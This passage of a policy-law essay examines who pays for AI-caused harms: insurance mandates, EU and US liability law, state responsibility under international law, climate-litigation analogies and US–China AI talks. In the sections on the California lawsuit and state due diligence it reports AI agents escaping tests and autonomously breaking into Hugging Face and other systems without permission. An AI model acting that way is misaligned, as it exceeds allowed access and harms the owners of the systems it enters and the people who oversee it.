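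Price-Anderson payments were probably a minor part of this pressure. The risks the utilities shared, as Rees described them, were mainly public anger and tougher regulation, and he thought the institute's influence depended partly on the federal regulator behind it. Most utilities then also served separate regions, so they could share safety information without losing customers. If an accident disgraces one AI developer, its rivals may gain its customers, which gives them less reason to help prevent the accident.

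The act also limits what the industry has to pay. Once both layers are exhausted, victims or taxpayers bear the rest unless Congress finds another source of money, so critics call the cap a subsidy. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. If the aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, developers have to care about losses above the cap too.

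### Insurance as a form of regulation

An insurer that must pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it more for taking risks. But insurance also makes policyholders less careful, because someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists call this effect moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the benefits outweigh it.

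Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI development safer, but probably won't unless governments intervene. He recommends requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover all of them, and with no competitors it would have less reason to underprice the risk to win business. Ideally the developers would own it together, an arrangement similar to the mutual company that one expert in Saeri and colleagues' study proposed. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a *pure captive*, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks, because the developer would still bear the risk.

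Trout thinks a broad requirement to insure against all kinds of AI harm would work less well, partly because the market already punishes a company whose products often fail in small ways. He works for an AI underwriting company, which could benefit from such a policy, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

Ordinary insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their coverage of errors by AI agents and chatbots. If governments required insurance that nobody was willing to sell, they would effectively ban the most dangerous models. Some people would welcome such a ban, but legislators should choose it openly.

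### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or the loss of private data must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or its link to the harm if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them.

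Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an injured patient could use it but a hospital couldn't. In most cases, a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that a careless developer's AI had caused a loss. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, and Riedenstein reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. A hospital that wants to sue for carelessness therefore has to rely on national law.

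The United States appears to have no federal liability law for AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would treat AI systems as products, while a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from some suits if they disclosed enough about their models. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told developers in September 2026 to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. A government that relies on liability instead of safety rules is responsible for making sure that victims can use it. Many would now struggle to do so, especially if a developer used the model only internally, because product liability generally applies to products that a company sells.

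States could fill some of these gaps by adopting the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would make developers, distributors and deployers of a defective AI model jointly and severally liable for harm they helped to cause, and it would void contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers. Following industry practice would not by itself be a defence, much as in *The T.J. Hooper*. But the bill covers only companies that worked on or supplied the model that caused the harm, so it wouldn't reach a rival whose only role was to make other developers hurry.

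California already has a narrower law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law may matter in the first suit over the Hugging Face attack, which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed against OpenAI on September 29. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

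The group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, which covers people who knowingly enter a system without permission. Even if OpenAI can't blame its agents, it can still argue that no human at the company knew what the agents were doing. But the complaint alleges that the company knew they were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

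The group wasn't a victim of the attack but says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible. But the group is suing under an unfair competition law that doesn't let private plaintiffs recover damages. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, so the case won't decide how to divide a loss among several developers.

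Hugging Face had not sued when the group filed its case. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead. If a well-known technology company lacks the time and resources to sue a leading developer, most hospitals probably do too.

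## Whether a state can be held responsible for failing to regulate or to agree

Some victims will recover nothing from the developer that harmed them, and may ask why the developer's government didn't prevent the harm. If they live abroad, their own government can take up the complaint under international law, which sometimes requires one state to compensate another for harm it should have prevented. It is much harder to show that a state broke the law by failing to agree.

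### How a company's act can make a state responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles aren't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treats many of them as existing law.

A state is responsible for an act or omission if it is *attributable* to the state and *breaches* one of the state's international obligations. The conduct of a ministry, court or legislature is attributable to the state, but a private company's conduct normally isn't. The main exceptions are conduct that the government directed or later adopted as its own. For example, an attack on a foreign network is attributable to the state if a ministry directed developer A to carry it out, but an accidental escape of A's agents from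 a test isn't, even if the government is one of A's customers.

The state may still be responsible for failing to prevent the attack. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ found that they had not at first been acting for Iran. But Iran had a duty to protect the embassy and did almost nothing, so it was responsible for that failure. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, it became an act of the state.

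A state usually meets a duty of this kind through *due diligence*, which means taking reasonable steps to stop serious harm, including harm by private parties under its control. Whether the state knew of the danger matters a great deal. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and failed to warn the ships. A government that learns that a developer's agents have escaped and are attacking foreign hospitals is in a similar position, because it can warn the hospitals even if it could not have prevented the escape.

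### When several states are at fault

Article 47 of the commission's articles applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, such as one committed during a joint military operation. The injured state can claim against any of them but can't recover more than its loss, and a state that pays may have a claim against the others.

Two governments that separately fail to regulate their developers commit two wrongful acts, even if the result is a single accident, so Article 47 doesn't clearly apply. To fill this gap, *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) proposes that states share responsibility when their wrongful acts contribute to an injury that can't be divided into separate parts. A state that pays for the whole injury can then recover from the others, as the University of Amsterdam's *Presentation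 of the Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility* explains. The principles are a proposal by scholars, and they don't settle how to divide responsibility between a state and a company.

They also leave room for argument about the shares. In the example with two governments and three developers, G had a Shapley value of 11/30 and H had 6/30. If the accident cost another country $850 million and G paid all of it, then under those values G could recover 6/17, or $300 million, from H. H might reply that the developers should pay most of the bill, or that each government should pay half because both failed in the same way. International law has no fixed formula for choosing between these answers.

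### What courts have decided about climate change

In July 2025, the ICJ gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on states' duties concerning climate change. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that such opinions aren't binding but are highly persuasive, and that this one is likely to be especially influential because it was unanimous.

According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate the emissions of private companies, so the companies' conduct need not be attributed to it. The judges were responding to some governments' argument that they weren't responsible for those emissions. A state breaks its duty if it fails to take "all measures which were within its power" to prevent significant harm, not simply because harm occurs. The judges expected more from states with greater capabilities.

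Governments also disagreed about causation. Some thought it impossible to prove when so many countries had contributed to the harm, while others wanted courts to presume it. The judges rejected both positions. A state can breach its duty without causing damage, and it must still stop the breach. To receive compensation, an injured state has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its loss. It can pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing the rest, and that wrongdoer can't avoid responsibility by showing that others contributed too.

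If the size of the loss is uncertain, the ICJ can, in exceptional cases, award a single overall sum. It did this in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm during a war involving several states and armed groups. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion, so a state with poor evidence of its losses may win and still recover only a small part of what it claimed.

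The Dutch courts had already rejected the argument that one country's share is too small to matter. The environmental group Urgenda sued the Netherlands for doing too little about emissions, and the government replied that Dutch cuts would barely affect the world's climate. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It based the state's duty to cut emissions on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

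The Dutch Supreme Court held that each country is responsible for its own share of emissions and can't avoid that responsibility by comparing its share with the rest of the world's, as *The "Strongest" Climate Ruling Yet* explains. Otherwise every country could use the same excuse, much as each of Glover's bandits could say he took only one bean from each bowl. The judges left the government free to choose how to cut emissions. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the judgment as implemented, although the pandemic helped by reducing emissions in 2020.

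### How far these decisions apply to AI

The ICJ's reasoning about private companies fits AI developers well, but it applies only where the state already has a duty to prevent the harm. In the climate opinion, that was a duty to prevent harm to the environment. The Albanian case supports a broader duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used against other states, but the United States and Britain have both questioned whether customary international law imposes such a duty in cyberspace. A state that complained about an attack by AI agents would probably first have to show that it does.

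Human rights law provides a stronger basis for holding states responsible in Europe. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish dump in Istanbul and killed 39 people living nearby, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. The authorities knew about a specific danger and had the power to reduce it, so the court didn't need a treaty that set a safety target for rubbish dumps. A European government that ignored a specific warning about an AI system might be responsible on the same grounds.

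*Urgenda* is a weaker precedent because the judges could rely on an existing numerical target. Scientists and governments had broadly agreed for years that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020, and the judges chose the bottom of that range. No comparable agreement exists on how much computing power an AI developer may use or how quickly its models may improve, so a judge would have to invent any such limit.

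But a court can identify some omissions without a target. A claimant could fairly easily argue that a diligent government should require leading developers in its country to report serious incidents, since the European Union and three American states have already passed such rules. It would be much harder to argue that diligence requires a year-long pause, because no government has imposed one.

The US government could reply that it relied on voluntary measures. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, the White House said in early December that signatories of its AI accord had agreed to appoint an external auditor by the end of the month. This is some evidence of effort, but the government's attempts to block US states' safety laws would count against it.

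Timing could also defeat a claim. In a complaint about the Medicare portal, for instance, Australia would have to show that American officials should have foreseen such an intrusion by June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Those officials would find it much harder to excuse a similar intrusion in 2027.

In one respect, causation is easier to prove in AI than in climate change. Investigators may be able to use a hospital's logs to trace its shutdown to one developer's agents, whereas no single factory causes a particular flood. The injured state would still have to show that a reasonable rule would probably have prevented the attack. If it complains about the AI race as a whole, it also has to show how each country's developers contributed. Climate lawyers can use national emissions figures, but countries have no agreed way to measure contributions to an AI race, and a country's spending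 or computing power may be a poor measure of how careless its developers are.

*Urgenda*'s answer to countries that call their contribution too small to matter applies to AI better than its emissions target does. Suppose developers in three countries each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. If one country passes a rule that halves the risk from its own developer, the total falls to about 23%, even if the others do nothing. The rule would make no difference only if another developer were certain to cause the disaster anyway, which a country can't usually claim. The country could more reasonably object that its rule might drive development to a more careless country.

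### Why a failure to agree is harder to challenge

A government can regulate its own developers alone, but a treaty needs other states to agree, so states have no general duty to conclude one. They sometimes have a duty to negotiate, which they can break by refusing to attend or by insisting on their own position without considering any change. A state that negotiates seriously can still refuse the final terms.

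The most famous duty of this kind is in Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the treaty's members promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. In 2014, the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states. The Marshall Islands argued that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which weren't bound by the treaty, had a similar duty under customary international law.

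Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the other six nuclear powers agreed to take part. In October 2016, the ICJ dismissed the remaining three cases without deciding whether anyone had failed to negotiate. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the cases began, because the three governments could not have known that the Marshall Islands was accusing them of breaking the law. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear powers at a conference in Mexico two months before filing the cases, but the court found the statement too general to make that accusation clear. The judges split 8–8 in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

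A country with a complaint about AI could easily avoid that mistake by writing to the other government, naming the duty and the conduct that broke it, and asking for a reply. But neither the United States nor China has given the ICJ general jurisdiction over claims against it, and no AI treaty contains a duty like the one in Article VI.

In its climate opinion, the ICJ held that all states, including those outside the climate treaties, must make good-faith efforts towards collective action on climate change. A lawyer could argue for a similar duty on dangerous AI, since some of its risks also cross borders. But the climate duty grew out of decades of environmental law and treaties, while governments have only recently begun to discuss the most capable AI models.

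The UN General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on AI from the ICJ without American or Chinese consent. The court's climate opinion took almost 28 months. At that pace, an opinion on AI requested in January 2027 might arrive in the spring of 2029, and developers may have released several generations of models by then.

### What governments agreed to in 2025 and 2026

| Meeting | Outcome | Likely legal effect |
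|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the United States and Britain refused | None, because it was voluntary |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration | None, because it was voluntary |
| Washington, September 2026 | The United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | At most a duty to talk and to set up the channel |
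| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump announced future "joint guardrails" with China | Probably none, because the terms are unknown |

Britain and the United States broke no law when they refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity and didn't deal adequately with national security, and Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain's complaint was fair, because the statement set no limits that could have slowed a race. But a government that finds a text too weak should offer a stronger one. Signing such a text deserves little credit either, since both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later and it did not require them to regulate anyone.

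The US–China talks were more practical. China's commerce ministry announced in September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In later announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits and to set up the incident channel. They expected another exchange by the end of November.

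Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents.

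The channel can work only if each government knows what its companies have done. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both would need domestic rules that make large companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. The United States had no such federal rule by early December. So a failure to regulate at home can also prevent an international agreement from working, and the government that lacks the rule can't blame the other for the missing reports.

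A warning through the channel would shift responsibility between states much as a developer's report does at home. If China told the US government that an American developer's agents were inside a Chinese power grid, American officials would know about the danger, as the International Court of Justice found Albania must have known about the mines in its waters in 1946.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports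 that Trump then announced joint guardrails but gave no details or dates. As of early December, neither government appears to have published terms for them.

A leader's public statements can sometimes legally bind a state. In 1974, the ICJ held that France was bound by statements from its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Those statements specified what France would stop doing, whereas "joint guardrails" could refer to almost anything. A closer precedent is *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018), where Bolivia argued that decades of Chilean statements obliged Chile to negotiate over access to the sea. The ICJ disagreed, because a state can say that it is willing to negotiate without accepting a legal duty to do so.

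It is also too early to blame either side for the lack of detail. The public doesn't know which terms each government proposed or refused, and two months is a short time for rivals to negotiate. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. If they continue to announce talks without terms, each government should publish its own proposal, so that people can tell whether the two sides made serious proposals but couldn't agree, or never made any.

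### Suing a government at home

A victim might instead sue a government in its own courts. Governments are generally immune from such suits unless they have agreed to allow them. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims against the federal government, but the *discretionary-function exception* excludes claims about official choices based on policy.

Courts apply this exception in two steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988):

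1. Did the official have a choice? If a law or regulation required a particular step and the official skipped it, the exception doesn't apply.
2. Was it the kind of choice that involves social, economic or political policy? If so, the government is immune, even if the official chose badly.

In *Berkovitz*, a baby caught polio from a vaccine. His family claimed that officials had licensed it without first receiving safety data that the rules required, and the Supreme Court let that claim continue. Four years earlier, the Court had ruled for the government in *United States v. Varig Airlines*, which concerned fires on passenger planes. Aviation officials had only spot-checked whether manufacturers met safety standards, and the Court considered this a policy choice about how to use limited staff.

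Amodei's comparison of AI models to airplanes implies that victims' chances of suing the government would depend on how much the law required of officials. If Congress created an agency and let it decide which models to test, a hospital harmed by a dangerous model probably couldn't sue the government for failing to test it. The hospital would have a much better case if the law required three named tests before every release and officials approved the model after two. It has almost no case if Congress never passes a law, because the Federal Tort Claims Act mostly makes the government liable only where a private person would be, and a private person can't be liable for failing to legislate.

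Constitutional claims face a similar obstacle, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally gives people no right to government protection from private violence. Dutch judges reached a different result in *Urgenda* partly because the European Convention on Human Rights requires governments to protect life against some private threats.

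Foreign victims have even fewer options. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes injuries suffered in another country, even if an official in Washington made the careless decision. An Australian patient couldn't ordinarily avoid this exclusion by suing the United States in Australia, because courts usually give foreign governments immunity for decisions about how to govern.

Immunity is reasonable because if every policy choice could lead to damages, officials might approve nothing, and judges would end up setting national budgets. But a government that is immune in court should be more willing to explain its choices elsewhere.

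### Inquiries, elections and treaty reviews

A parliamentary inquiry can examine a decision that no court will review. It can ask when ministers were warned, what terms they offered another government, and why they rejected that government's response. The answers may embarrass a minister into resigning even if nobody broke the law.

People harmed abroad can't vote at all, and voters at home have to judge a government's whole record at once, so they may re-elect it for its economic policy even if they dislike what it did about AI. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters. The cabinet resigned a month later, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the March 2021 election, and he remained in office until 2024.

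The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, reviews countries that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It interprets the right to life as requiring governments to protect people from foreseeable threats by private companies. The committee could ask the American or British government what it has done to stop AI agents from attacking hospitals, and publish its criticism, but it can't impose a penalty. It doesn't review mainland China, which signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it.

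The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States and Britain signed in 2024, requires each state to report within two years of becoming a party on how it is carrying out the convention. A future agreement could also require each government to report on failed negotiations, stating which limits it had proposed, which it had rejected and why. The other governments could correct its account.
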